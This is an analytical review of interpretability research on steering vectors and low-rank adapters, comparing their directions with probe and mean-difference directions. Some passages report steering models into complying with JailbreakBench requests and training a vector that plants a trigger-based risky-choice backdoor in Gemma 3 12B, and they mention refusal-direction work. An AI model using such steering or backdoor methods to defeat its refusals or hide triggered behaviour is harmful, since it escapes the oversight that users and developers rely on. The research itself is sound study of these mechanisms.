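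The short training may have affected ReFT more than LoRA. A DiReFT adapter adds (w₁·h + b)w₂ to the stream. If both factors started at zero, neither would receive a gradient, so at least one must start nonzero. If w₂ starts as a random unit vector, its coordinates in the 8B model are typically about 0.016 in size. Eight Adam steps at the learning rate used here, 0.003, would move each coordinate by at most about 0.024, so a good part of the random start could remain and lower ReFT's cosine with all the other directions. LoRA's B normally starts at zero, so it has no random start to retain.

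The probe used only the last token of each prompt, while the adapters acted on every token. The mismatch is larger in JailbreakBench, where the probe learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while the adapters learned to reproduce the openings of compliant answers. A direction for "this request is harmless" could lead a model to comply, but so could a change unrelated to how the model represents the request.

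The adapters in all the blocks, from 16 in the smallest model to 80 in the largest, were trained together, so no single block's direction had to produce the behaviour alone. The average over blocks is unlikely to hide a few blocks where the probe and the adapter agree closely, because none of the standard deviations over blocks for RFM and LoRA exceeds 0.04. One block with a cosine of 0.5 would push the standard deviation above 0.05, even among 80 blocks.

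On some tasks, the directions also had very different effects. Without steering, the models complied with 2–14% of the JailbreakBench requests. The RFM direction, with a learned strength, raised this to 65–88%, while the LoRA and ReFT adapters lowered it to 0–2%. The training completions contained only the beginning of an answer, and the adapters trained on them damaged the models badly. LoRA lowered average accuracy across all 11 tasks by 45 to 67 percentage points. The cosines between LoRA and ReFT on this task, 0.09 to 0.13, are among the highest in the table, but both adapters had failed. LoRA also did poorly on Grandiloquent, the task with the most overlap with the probe, scoring 20–67% against 65–89% for the RFM direction.

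In the 70B model, the LoRA adapter and the RFM direction scored similarly on GSM8K (98% and 96%) and translation (97% and 95%). Their average cosine was 0.01 on both tasks, as expected by chance. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't require similar directions, at least when the strength can vary with the input.

Hsu and colleagues also steered with the mean-difference vector, but they left it out of the cosine comparison. Steering with this vector at a learned strength gave an average accuracy of 59–87%, compared with 59–88% for RFM. A probe direction can be far from the mean difference for the same data. An adapter nearly perpendicular to the RFM direction could therefore still be closer to the mean difference, but these results can't show whether it is.

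### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

A direction detects a behaviour if activations with and without the behaviour differ along it. It causes the behaviour if adding it to the activations makes the model show the behaviour. The two-dimensional example showed that a direction can do one without doing the other.

Training an adapter rewards only the second property. Hsu and colleagues tested whether the resulting output directions also have the first. They projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto a direction to get one number per prompt, then fitted a linear model to predict the kind of prompt from that number. They trained the model on at most 100 prompts and tested it on at most 100 others. Guessing would score about 50%.

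| Direction | Accuracy averaged over blocks | Accuracy at the best block |
|---|---|---|
| RFM probe | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| LoRA output direction | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT output direction | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random (Gaussian) | 66–68% | 87–95% |

LoRA's directions beat random ones by an average of only 4 to 6 points across blocks. Hsu and colleagues conclude that directions learned through fine-tuning are unreliable for monitoring concepts. RFM did well partly because they had fitted its directions to make this same distinction on prompts from the same source.

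The random directions do surprisingly well, and a rough calculation suggests why. Let r be the distance between the average activations of the two classes, divided by the typical distance of an activation from its own class average. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks both distances by a factor of about √d, so the model's width cancels out. If the projected values follow normal distributions with equal spread, the expected accuracy is

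1/2 + arctan(r/2)/π

This is 66% for r = 1.1. Two templates that differ by a whole sentence could easily produce a gap that large, and almost any direction would then pick up some of it.

The same calculation explains the narrow gap at the best block. The best-block score is the highest of 16 to 80 scores, so chance raises it. If the random directions at different blocks are independent, their average accuracies imply best scores of about 86% in the 1B model (87% measured), 90% in Qwen (92% measured), 91% in the 8B model (90% measured) and 96% in the 70B model (95% measured). A LoRA direction that reaches 97% at its best block might therefore have done so by chance, without any special relation to the behaviour.

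The projection test may also understate how closely the adapters' directions relate to the behaviour. A LoRA output direction is a displacement, but the test uses it as a linear function without adjusting for how activations vary. The mean difference also separates examples less well than a probe when used this way. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time. The mean difference did so only 60–89% of the time, even though it generally steered well. A direction that detects a concept poorly may therefore still be related to it.

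Directions associated with a behaviour can also fail to cause it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, answer correctly more often by adding directions related to success. The directions came from sources including a probe, the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and trained adapters. None of the seven directions consistently improved accuracy on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small.

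Hsu and colleagues tested only each adapter's output vector, B, as a detector, not its input vector, A. In LoRA, the natural detector is the number A·x, which sets the adapter's strength. If A·x were large on C++ prompts and small on Python prompts, the adapter would be a good C++ detector even if B separated the two poorly.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters on 448 weight matrices of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. For each adapter, they collected the passages with the largest values of A·x and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in such solutions, and another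 to single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model classified 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons.

This suggests that input vectors can detect something recognisable, but Ward and colleagues did not measure how well they detect a labelled behaviour. Their steering experiments with the adapters' directions were also inconclusive. Effects were visible only at strengths more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model tended to backtrack.

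There is also reason to doubt that A has to detect the behaviour. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) froze A at random values and trained only B. With rank 32, Llama-2-7B then scored 45.4% on MMLU, compared with 44.8% when both were trained and 43.1% without an adapter. This shows that an adapter can work well without learning what to respond to, but the result may not carry over to rank one, because 32 random input vectors preserve far more information about the input than one does.

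### Steering with a random direction

The study's own steering method sits between a probe and an adapter. Contextual linear activation steering keeps a direction u fixed and learns only its strength:

h + (c·h + b)u

Training fits c and b at every block, using the same ten examples and loss as the adapters. This produces a rank-one adapter on the residual stream with a fixed output direction. Replacing u with a random vector shows how much steering a learned strength can achieve without a meaningful direction.

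| Direction | Accuracy with a fixed strength | Accuracy with a learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM probe | 51–74% | 59–88% |
| Random (Gaussian) | 23–36% | 47–72% |

The unsteered models averaged 19–32%. Across the four models, a random direction added about 5 points at a fixed strength and 38 at a learned strength, while the RFM probe's direction added 43 and 56, respectively. With a learned strength, a random direction thus achieved about two-thirds of the probe direction's gain. Steering a single coordinate of the stream at each block worked about as well as steering a random direction.

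The output gradient explains how this is possible. If g is the loss gradient at one token, adding αu changes the loss there by approximately α(g·u). If α is the same at every token, the total change is proportional to the average of g·u. For a random u, g·u is positive at some tokens and negative at others, so much of the effect cancels. A learned α that varies by token can take the opposite sign to g·u at each one, so every change lowers the loss. For a random direction g·u is small, but larger strengths can compensate, and the model has 16 to 80 blocks at which to apply them.

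Some of the gap between fixed and learned strengths could come from the search range. Hsu and colleagues tried only positive fixed strengths, up to 4 in Qwen and 1 in the Llama models, while the learned strengths had no such limits. But another experiment suggests that making the strength depend on the input also matters. When they used RFM directions and trained one constant strength per block by gradient descent, accuracy was only 36–54%. They didn't run this version with random directions.

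Learned strengths also helped mean-difference vectors in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which covered nine languages and 14 behaviours. The learned strengths beat a constant strength in all nine models tested, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. However, performance dropped substantially without a penalty that kept the strengths near a value known to work.

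In a purely linear model, a random direction would hardly work. Zhu and colleagues analyse a layer that has to learn a particular change in its output. If B is frozen, the best A reproduces only the part of that change that lies along B. At rank one and a width of 4,096, a random B would capture on average 1/4,096 of the change's squared size. But a language model's loss specifies only the next token, which many different changes can produce. In an experiment with the summarisation model BART at rank 16, training A with a random B produced summaries that scored 42.4 for overlap with reference summaries, only slightly below the 42.9 from training B with a random A.

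Work on random subspaces also shows that training can often find a solution in a space chosen without regard to the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a small pretrained language model could learn to classify sentiment when training was confined to a random subspace with 0.43–0.62% as many dimensions as the weights it replaced. The *CoSA* (2026) method for adapting language models fixes random projections and trains only a small core between them. Neither result shows that a single random direction should be enough.

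The direction matters much more on some tasks than on others. The figures below are gains over the unsteered model when the steering strength is learned, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Gain with RFM direction | Gain with random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 89 | 90 |
| LeetCode | 62 | 62 |
| MMLU | 57 | 56 |
| GSM8K | 52 | 50 |
| MNMT | 47 | 56 |
| ToxicChat | 34 | 32 |
| IMDb | 77 | 37 |
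| JailbreakBench | 72 | 27 |
| Grandiloquent | 70 | 7 |
| TLDR | 33 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 22 | 2 |

Some of the tasks in the upper half may be easy for a random direction because of their prompts. The MMLU prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, the Repetition prompt tells it to keep repeating its first sentence, and the GSM8K prompt forbids explanations. Anything that makes the model disregard these instructions could produce the target behaviour. The Grandiloquent prompt also has a contrary instruction, to use childlike words, but ignoring it gives ordinary English rather than rare vocabulary. Disregarding an instruction can't explain the target behaviour on LeetCode, where the model has to use C++ in particular, or on the translations into Chinese and French.

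Sadeghi and Becker found another case where a disturbance had some of the intended effect when they steered three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference turned an additional 18–44% into admissions, while random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text turned an additional 1–9%. At greater strengths, random directions changed these uncertain answers much more often than confident ones. When a model is already close to showing a behaviour, a disturbance may be enough to produce it, and the direction then matters less.

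On the six tasks where a random direction does as well as the probe's, the training loss barely depends on the adapter's output direction. An adapter can therefore learn the task without aligning with the probe's direction, even if that direction would also have worked. On these tasks, a near-zero cosine is weak evidence about whether the model represents the behaviour along the probe's direction.

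The choice of direction makes a large difference on Grandiloquent and IMDb, which are also the tasks where LoRA overlaps with the probe beyond chance in every model. LeetCode and TLDR don't fit this pattern. On LeetCode, random directions do as well as the probe's, yet the overlap for RFM and LoRA exceeds chance in three of the models. On TLDR, the choice of direction matters, but the overlap doesn't exceed chance in any model.

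Accuracy on the target task also doesn't measure everything a good direction provides. When Hsu and colleagues steered towards step-by-step reasoning with random directions, average accuracy across all 11 tasks fell by 11 to 13 points. With RFM directions, the change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1. But RFM directions weren't always better. Steering the 70B model towards refusal lowered accuracy by 30 points with the RFM direction and by 10 with a random one.

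## Trained constant vectors compared with mean-difference vectors

The rank-one adapters in Hsu and colleagues' experiments could vary their strength from token to token, which let even random directions achieve much of the gain. A bias adapter instead adds the same vector wherever it acts, as does steering with a mean-difference vector. A low cosine between these two vectors is therefore more likely to come from how researchers obtained them.

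### Facts learned as a single vector

Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers questions using facts that are only implicit in its training data. They used four tasks with Gemma 3 12B, each with a test that looks quite different from its training examples.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that always favour the risky option, or always the safe one | Describing its own attitude to risk |
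| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a trigger |
| Locations | Distances and compass directions between other cities and one with a codename, such as "City 12345" | Naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter codename | Describing the function in words and code |

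They trained a rank-64 adapter on the last MLP matrix of one layer at a time. The best layer was 22 for risky or safe behaviour, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for Tokyo. At these layers, a single adapter did at least as well on the test as adapters on every layer's MLP, except on the backdoor task, where every method did badly. On Functions and Locations, the all-layer adapters hardly generalised, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

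Like the caution adapter, the Functions and Locations adapters added vectors that lay almost entirely along one line. The absolute cosine was close to 1 for nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors from 40 tokens. But absolute cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' length or sign, so an adapter could still add a large multiple of the direction at one token and a small or negative multiple at another, which a constant vector could not reproduce.

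To test whether a constant vector was enough, Wang and colleagues extracted one from the adapter's output at the last 20 tokens of a training example, in two ways:

1. They took the first principal component of the 20 vectors, which is the direction that accounts for most of their variation.
2. They scaled each of the 20 vectors to length one and averaged them.

In both cases, the vector's length is the average projection of the adapter's output onto the chosen direction. If the adapter pushed one way at half the tokens and equally hard the other way at the rest, this average would be zero and the extracted vector would do nothing. On the Functions task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, although their results varied more and they generalised less well. Adding a constant vector therefore accounts for much of what the adapter does, but perhaps not all of it.

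Wang and colleagues also trained constant vectors, starting from random vectors of length one. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these did as well as the adapters or better. The researchers chose to add them at the last token before the answer for risky or safe behaviour, and only at the codename for Functions and Locations. An adapter runs on every token and has to learn from its inputs when to act, so training the constant vectors was an easier problem.

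On the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added one constant vector at the last token of every prompt. This made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one when it wasn't, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Some early evidence suggests that the vector acts through attention to the trigger.

Wang and colleagues don't report cosines between the adapters' directions and the directly trained vectors. They hypothesize that training finds one existing representation. Vectors from different random seeds had low cosines with each other, so if the hypothesis is right, training can apparently reach that representation along several directions.

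### Real names and codenames

For the anonymised tasks, Wang and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector by averaging the activations on many uses of the real name, such as "London" or "divide_by_four", and subtracting the activation on the codename. Adding this vector at the codename in early layers also gave good test performance, but its cosine similarity with the trained vector was very low.

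For a set of functions, they compared each function's trained vector with the mean-difference vectors for all of the functions, a control that the comparison on eleven tasks lacked. The trained vectors were no closer to the mean-difference vector for their own function than to those for the others.

The mean-difference vector unsurprisingly works in an early layer. If c is the activation on the codename and m is the average activation on the real name, adding m − c to c gives m. The later layers then process the codename almost as if it were the real name. The vector also contains every other difference between the two names, including spelling, while a trained vector needs to contain only what affects the answers.

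These extra differences could lower the cosine even if the two vectors share the useful part. Suppose the mean difference consists of a useful part of length 1 and an irrelevant perpendicular part of length 10. A trained vector exactly along the useful part would then have a cosine of only 0.10 with the mean difference. Still, at Gemma 3 12B's width of 3,840, that is about six standard deviations above the average for random vectors. The trained vectors were not measurably closer to the mean difference for their own function, as they should have been if the useful part were specific to each function.

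If the mean differences came from the residual stream, the two kinds of vector were also on different sides of Gemma 3's normalisation step. When a vector's coordinates are of similar size and the step's learned factors are positive, the cosine between the vector before and after scaling is

1/√(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the factors divided by their mean. If the two are equal, the cosine is 0.71. Only extremely uneven factors, with s around 10, would bring it down to 0.1, so the normalisation step probably isn't the main explanation.

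This is fairly good evidence that two constant vectors can teach a model the same fact without pointing in the same direction. Both vectors worked, and the control across functions makes a hidden match less likely. But the evidence comes from early layers, where replacing one name with another is easy. Wang and colleagues did not make the corresponding comparison for caution, which would mean subtracting activations on risky answers from activations on cautious ones.

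### Behavioural self-awareness from a rank-one adapter

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested whether constant vectors also work for other learned behaviours. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a habit it learned in training, even though no training example describes that habit. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic choices, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a word game. In the game, the model tries to get the other player to say a target word without saying the word or revealing this aim.

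They put a rank-one adapter on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. They then obtained constant vectors both by taking the first principal component of the adapter's effect over 20 tokens, as Wang and colleagues had done, and by training a vector from scratch to make the desired completions more probable. The table gives the proportion of answers that counted as self-aware.

| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
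|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rank adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the rank-one adapter in every column, even though only the adapter can vary its strength.

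Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B for risky choices and insecure code and obtained three directions from each: the adapter's output direction B, the first principal component and the vector trained from scratch. They computed cosines between the two behaviours rather than between two methods for the same behaviour, and did not compare these directions with mean differences.

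| | Insecure code: B | Insecure code: principal component | Insecure code: trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices: B | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Risky choices: principal component | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Risky choices: trained vector | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

These cosines average 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.011 for random vectors at this model's width of 5,120, although Bozoukov and colleagues describe them as near zero. Oddly, all the excess overlap is between directions from different methods, and the two directions from each method overlap no more than random vectors would.

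The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. A rank-one adapter adds multiples of B, and Qwen doesn't normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The principal component of the adapter's output at its own layer must therefore be B or −B, and the two rows should match apart from sign. They don't, so the principal component probably came from a later layer, or the adapters in this comparison were not rank-one.

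Swapping the vectors between behaviours gives stronger evidence that each is specific to its own behaviour. Vectors for risky choices produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18–22% of the time, and vectors for insecure code produced self-aware answers about risky choices 10–11% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the insecure-code directions from the risky-choice vectors, which still scored 0.92–1.00. The vectors were very likely to pass this test, because a cosine of 0.27 means that the removed part accounts for at most 7% of the vector's squared length.

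### Four ways to build a faithfulness vector

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) directly compared trained and mean-difference vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C (the "Stanford" cue). They wanted to make the models mention the cue in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

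Nguyen and colleagues built a vector for each combination of model, dataset and cue in four ways:

- The contrastive vector is the average activation on the model's own responses that acknowledge the cue, minus the average on those that don't.
- The synthetic vector is a mean difference too, but uses completions written from templates, so that no one has to generate and label responses.
- The specific optimised vector is a trained vector that makes completions acknowledging the particular cue more probable.
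- The generic optimised vector is trained towards one fixed completion, in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue.

They scaled each vector to the same length and added it to the residual stream at a single layer for every generated token. Within each setting, they used the same layer for all four vectors, so the cosines are easier to interpret than those for the renamed functions. The table shows the cosines between trained and mean-difference vectors for the Stanford cue on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

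| Model | Layer | Contrastive–specific | Contrastive–generic | Synthetic–specific | Synthetic–generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The absolute values average 0.016, compared with about 0.014 for random vectors in these models. So there is no sign of overlap, even between the synthetic and specific vectors, which both come from texts that acknowledge the same cue.

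Short training might explain some of this. The trained vectors started with length 1, had a maximum length of 5 and were trained for at most 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. If the optimiser was Adam, the first step in Gemma 3 12B would have had a length of about 0.05 × √3,840 = 3.1, and the vector could have reached the maximum length on the second step. Its direction would then depend heavily on the signs of the first few gradients.

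The contrastive vectors may also be noisy on GPQA. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe ranked a response that acknowledged the cue above one that didn't only 61% of the time, so the two groups of activations were hard to tell apart. With 171 responses in one group and 112 in the other, sampling error in the mean difference has a typical length of

√(1/171 + 1/112) ≈ 0.12

times the typical distance of an activation from its group's average. If the true difference were that small too, the estimated vector would have a cosine of only about 0.7 with it. In this model the contrastive vector agreed well with the synthetic one, so it isn't mostly noise. In the two smaller models they agreed much less.

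### Where the vectors had an effect

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the cosines that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared direction. This follows only if both vectors change the behaviour in the setting where the researchers measured the cosine. The next table shows how the contrastive vectors affected Gemma 3 12B with the Stanford cue. The middle columns give the share of responses that gained or lost an acknowledgment, and the last column gives the net change with a 90% confidence interval. BBH is a collection of reasoning problems.

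| Dataset | Layer | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 0.29 | 0.03 | +0.26 ± 0.07 |
| BBH | 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 | +0.10 ± 0.05 |
| GPQA | 15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.06 ± 0.09 |

On MMLU, all four methods raised the rate of acknowledging the cue by 0.24 to 0.28. With the contrastive vector, the overall rate rose from 0.62 to 0.89, while the share of answers that followed the cue rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. Among answers that followed the cue, the share that didn't acknowledge it fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

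But the cosines come from GPQA, where the effect could easily be zero. In the smaller models, the net changes on GPQA were +0.02 (Gemma 3 4B) and +0.05 (Qwen3.5 9B), and the published shares imply intervals of about ±0.07 for both, so both intervals include zero. Two vectors that have no effect would also produce similar behaviour, whatever the angle between them.

Some of the MMLU evidence might carry over to GPQA. The contrastive vectors for the two datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.78, although they came from layers 15 and 10. When Nguyen and colleagues applied vectors from one dataset to another, the size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset they tested on. The contrastive vector from GPQA would therefore probably count as effective on MMLU. They ran the transfer tests with all four kinds of vector but present results only for the contrastive ones, so it is unclear whether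 the optimised vectors from GPQA work on MMLU.

The GPQA cosines also put only a loose limit on the MMLU cosines. Even if an optimised vector is exactly perpendicular to GPQA's contrastive vector, its cosine with MMLU's contrastive vector could be as high as √(1 − 0.78²) = 0.63, if we treat the two layers as one space. The optimised vector for MMLU may also differ from the one for GPQA. A near-zero cosine on MMLU seems likely, since every cosine in three models was near zero on GPQA, but no one has reported it.

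A further problem is that the effect hardly depended on any property of the vector. It was similar for all four methods and for vectors from different cues and datasets, and it barely changed with strength. At strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, the contrastive vector increased acknowledgment on MMLU by 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28. Acknowledgment may have been near its maximum on MMLU, but not on GPQA, where the rate over all four cues rose from 0.47 to 0.53, 0.54 and 0.53.

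The same pattern would appear if almost any small disturbance made Gemma 3 12B mention the cue more often. Random directions did little at a fixed strength on the eleven tasks, but Sadeghi and Becker found that such directions could make a model admit ignorance when it was already uncertain. Mentioning a cue in the prompt could be similarly easy to trigger. Nguyen and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so they can't rule this out. If random vectors had the same effect, the low cosines would be uninformative, because the behaviour would not depend on the direction.

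### Vectors for an author's style

A newer comparison of a different behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in the style of a particular author. They computed the contrastive vector as the average activation on three of the author's real abstracts minus the average on the model's own abstracts for the same papers. This keeps the topic fixed, so the difference should mostly reflect how the author writes.

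The trained vectors came from a small network that read three of the author's abstracts and produced a vector for each layer. Popp and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained the network to make the author's real abstracts more probable. Both methods therefore aimed at the same texts, unlike the adapters and probes on the eleven tasks. Over 203 samples, the mean cosines between the trained and mean-difference vectors were −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at layers 18, 19 and 20. The standard deviation for a single random pair is 0.02. The cosines are negative on average, but not necessarily in every sample. If the vectors for different authors share a large common part, 203 samples provide little more information than one.

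Popp and colleagues measured style by whether a classifier attributed an abstract to the right author.

| Method | Authors seen in training | New authors |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Contrastive vectors | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Trained vectors | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Real abstracts by the author | 53.2% | 41.5% |

Popp and colleagues infer from this that at least two unrelated directions support the style equally well. However, the effects are small. Among the 203 authors seen in training, the contrastive vectors led to seven more correct attributions than no steering, and the trained vectors to eight more. With this many abstracts, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of 3.3 points, about as large as the gains. The gains for the 328 new authors make it more likely that both methods have some effect.

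Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the trained vectors might only make abstracts read more like human writing in general, rather than like a particular author's. They could test this by steering with another author's vector. The main version of the trained vectors acted at all 36 layers, while the contrastive vectors acted only at layers 18–20. A version trained for just those three layers scored 34.0%, only six abstracts above no steering.

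The two kinds of vector were not interchangeable when added at all 36 layers. Popp and colleagues found that contrastive vectors reduced validation accuracy to 2.5%, far below the result without steering. The trained vectors still worked, perhaps because training had set the strength of the vector at each layer.

Popp and colleagues also found that the contrastive vectors were concentrated in fewer coordinates than the trained vectors, which may help explain the low cosines. They divided the sum of each vector's absolute coordinates by its Euclidean length, which gives √k for a vector with k nonzero coordinates of equal size. The ratio was 17–19 for the contrastive vectors, equivalent to an even spread over about 300 to 380 of the 2,560 coordinates. It was about 40 for the trained vectors, which is what random Gaussian vectors would give. The model's ordinary activations had a ratio of about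 12, so they are also concentrated in few coordinates.

A mean difference tends to be large in coordinates where the activations are large and variable, while a gradient doesn't depend directly on the size of the activations. In the two-dimensional example, the units of one coordinate dominated the mean difference in this way. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before calculating the cosine would show whether the same thing happened here. If the cosine were still near zero, differences in scale could not be the reason.

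### A comparison where both vectors work

Comparing the vectors on MMLU, with the Stanford cue, in Gemma 3 12B at layer 10 would close the gap in Nguyen and colleagues' evidence. They have already built all four vectors for this setting and measured their effects, so the missing cosines would take little work to calculate. The comparison would also need several random vectors of the same length, and strengths below 2.5, where the effect should begin to fade if it depends on the vector.

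If the cosines were again at most 0.04 and the random vectors did nothing, similar behaviour would not require a shared direction in this case. If random vectors also raised acknowledgment by about 0.25, the experiment would provide little evidence about how trained and contrastive vectors are related. A moderate cosine, such as 0.3, would call for another test. One could remove the part of the optimised vector along the contrastive vector, leaving 95% of its length, and check whether the rest still worked.

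*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this kind of test for refusal. Both trained and mean-difference directions have large effects on refusal, and training can find an effective direction even when that direction must be perpendicular to the mean difference.

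## How well each method agrees with itself

Most of the near-zero cosines between trained and contrastive vectors come from comparing one vector of each kind. If a method gives a different vector each time it is run, the cosine between its vector and another method's will be low even when both methods are estimating the same direction. We therefore can't conclude much from a low cosine until we know how similar each method's own vectors are across repeated runs.

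### How noise lowers a cosine

Suppose that two methods both estimate a direction d. With every vector scaled to length one, we can write the two estimates as

u₁ = a₁d + e₁ and u₂ = a₂d + e₂

where a is an estimate's cosine with d, and e is an error perpendicular to d. In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the estimates is about a₁a₂. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.5 with d, their cosine with each other is only about 0.25.

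Repeating a method shows how large a is, because two runs of the same method have a cosine of about a². Call this the rerun agreement, r. If the methods estimate two different directions with a cosine of ρ, the expected cosine between single runs is

ρ√(r₁r₂)

Dividing the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂) therefore estimates ρ. Statisticians call this Spearman's correction for attenuation. A measured cosine of 0.25 becomes 1 if both methods have a rerun agreement of 0.25, but only 0.28 if both have 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues applied the correction to their comparison of the sizes of steering effects, but not to the cosines they reported.

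Averaging several runs also helps, because independent errors partly cancel. If single runs have a cosine of 0.5 with d, the average of ten runs has a cosine of about 0.88.

A useful rerun has to change whatever might cause the error. For a trained vector, this includes the random starting values and the training examples. A mean difference has no random start, so testing its stability requires new examples, because recomputing it from the same activations gives exactly the same vector. If two runs share starting values or examples, their errors are not independent and their agreement will be too high.

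### Trained vectors

Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues report cosines between reruns of a trained vector. They trained five vectors for the same renamed function, each with a different random seed, and the cosines between the vectors were low.

Differences between seeds could hide an overlap between the trained vectors and mean differences. Suppose the typical cosine between seeds was 0.1. Each run would then have a cosine of about 0.32 with the direction the runs share. A mean difference that has a cosine of 0.10 with a perfect trained vector, as in the earlier example, would have a cosine of only 0.03 with one of these runs. That is two standard deviations above chance in Gemma 3 12B, and the control that compared vectors across functions could easily miss it.

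Averaging the five runs would raise the expected cosine to about 0.06, assuming the runs are noisy versions of one direction. If they are separate solutions instead, their average might not work as a steering vector, which would be easy to check.

Trained vectors agreed better in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on acknowledging cues. The specific and generic optimised vectors, which differ in their target completions, had a cosine of 0.43 in Gemma 3 12B, 0.39 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen3.5 9B. These are not true reruns. The different targets probably lowered the agreement, while using the same prompts probably raised it. If the vectors grew from their starting length of 1 to their maximum of 5, a shared random start could have added at most 1/25, or 0.04, to the cosine.

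Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They trained steering vectors for 500 concepts in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for 100 concepts in Qwen2.5-32B, using 72 training examples per vector. For example, the vector for "terms related to online gambling and casinos" had to make the model work that concept into answers to unrelated questions.

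Bao and colleagues trained the vectors with two objectives. Ordinary language modelling makes answers containing the concept more probable, while a preference objective makes them more probable relative to answers without it. Some vectors acted on the whole sequence, and others only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

Cosines between vectors trained with different objectives were mostly above 0.50, and were higher for whole-sequence vectors than for prompt-only ones. Cosines between prompt-only and whole-sequence vectors were below 0.25 but never negative. Both sets of cosines were closer to zero in the larger models.

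Training seems to find a different direction depending on which tokens the vector acts on. Across objectives, prompt-only vectors have cosines of around 0.5 or more with each other, and so do whole-sequence vectors, but cosines between the two kinds stay below 0.25. Noise alone doesn't explain this gap, because if both kinds were noisy estimates of one direction, the cosines between them should also be around 0.5 or more.

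This makes the mismatch in tokens between Hsu and colleagues' probes and adapters a more plausible source of some of their disagreement.

Bao and colleagues used a single random seed for these vectors, so they can't compare the 0.50 with the agreement between reruns. The seed may also have given the vectors for both objectives the same random start. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors started with a length of about 2.8, and whole-sequence vectors mostly ended shorter than 10, so a shared start would add at least 0.08 to their cosine. Prompt-only vectors ended with lengths of 10 to 40, so a shared start would add at most 0.08 to theirs. This could partly explain why whole-sequence vectors agree more.

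Wu and colleagues also found high cosines between vectors trained with language modelling and with a preference objective, this time in Gemma 2 models. The vectors promoted similar vocabulary items, which suggests that their similarity doesn't come only from a shared random starting point. The researchers repeated training with three seeds and found that the best steering scores differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, but they didn't compare the directions themselves.

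The amount of training may explain some of the variation between studies. Bao and colleagues' settings imply between 72 and 288 updates per vector, compared with at most 20 in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments and at most eight for Hsu and colleagues' adapters. No one has tested this by tracking how agreement between seeds changes during training.

### Mean-difference vectors

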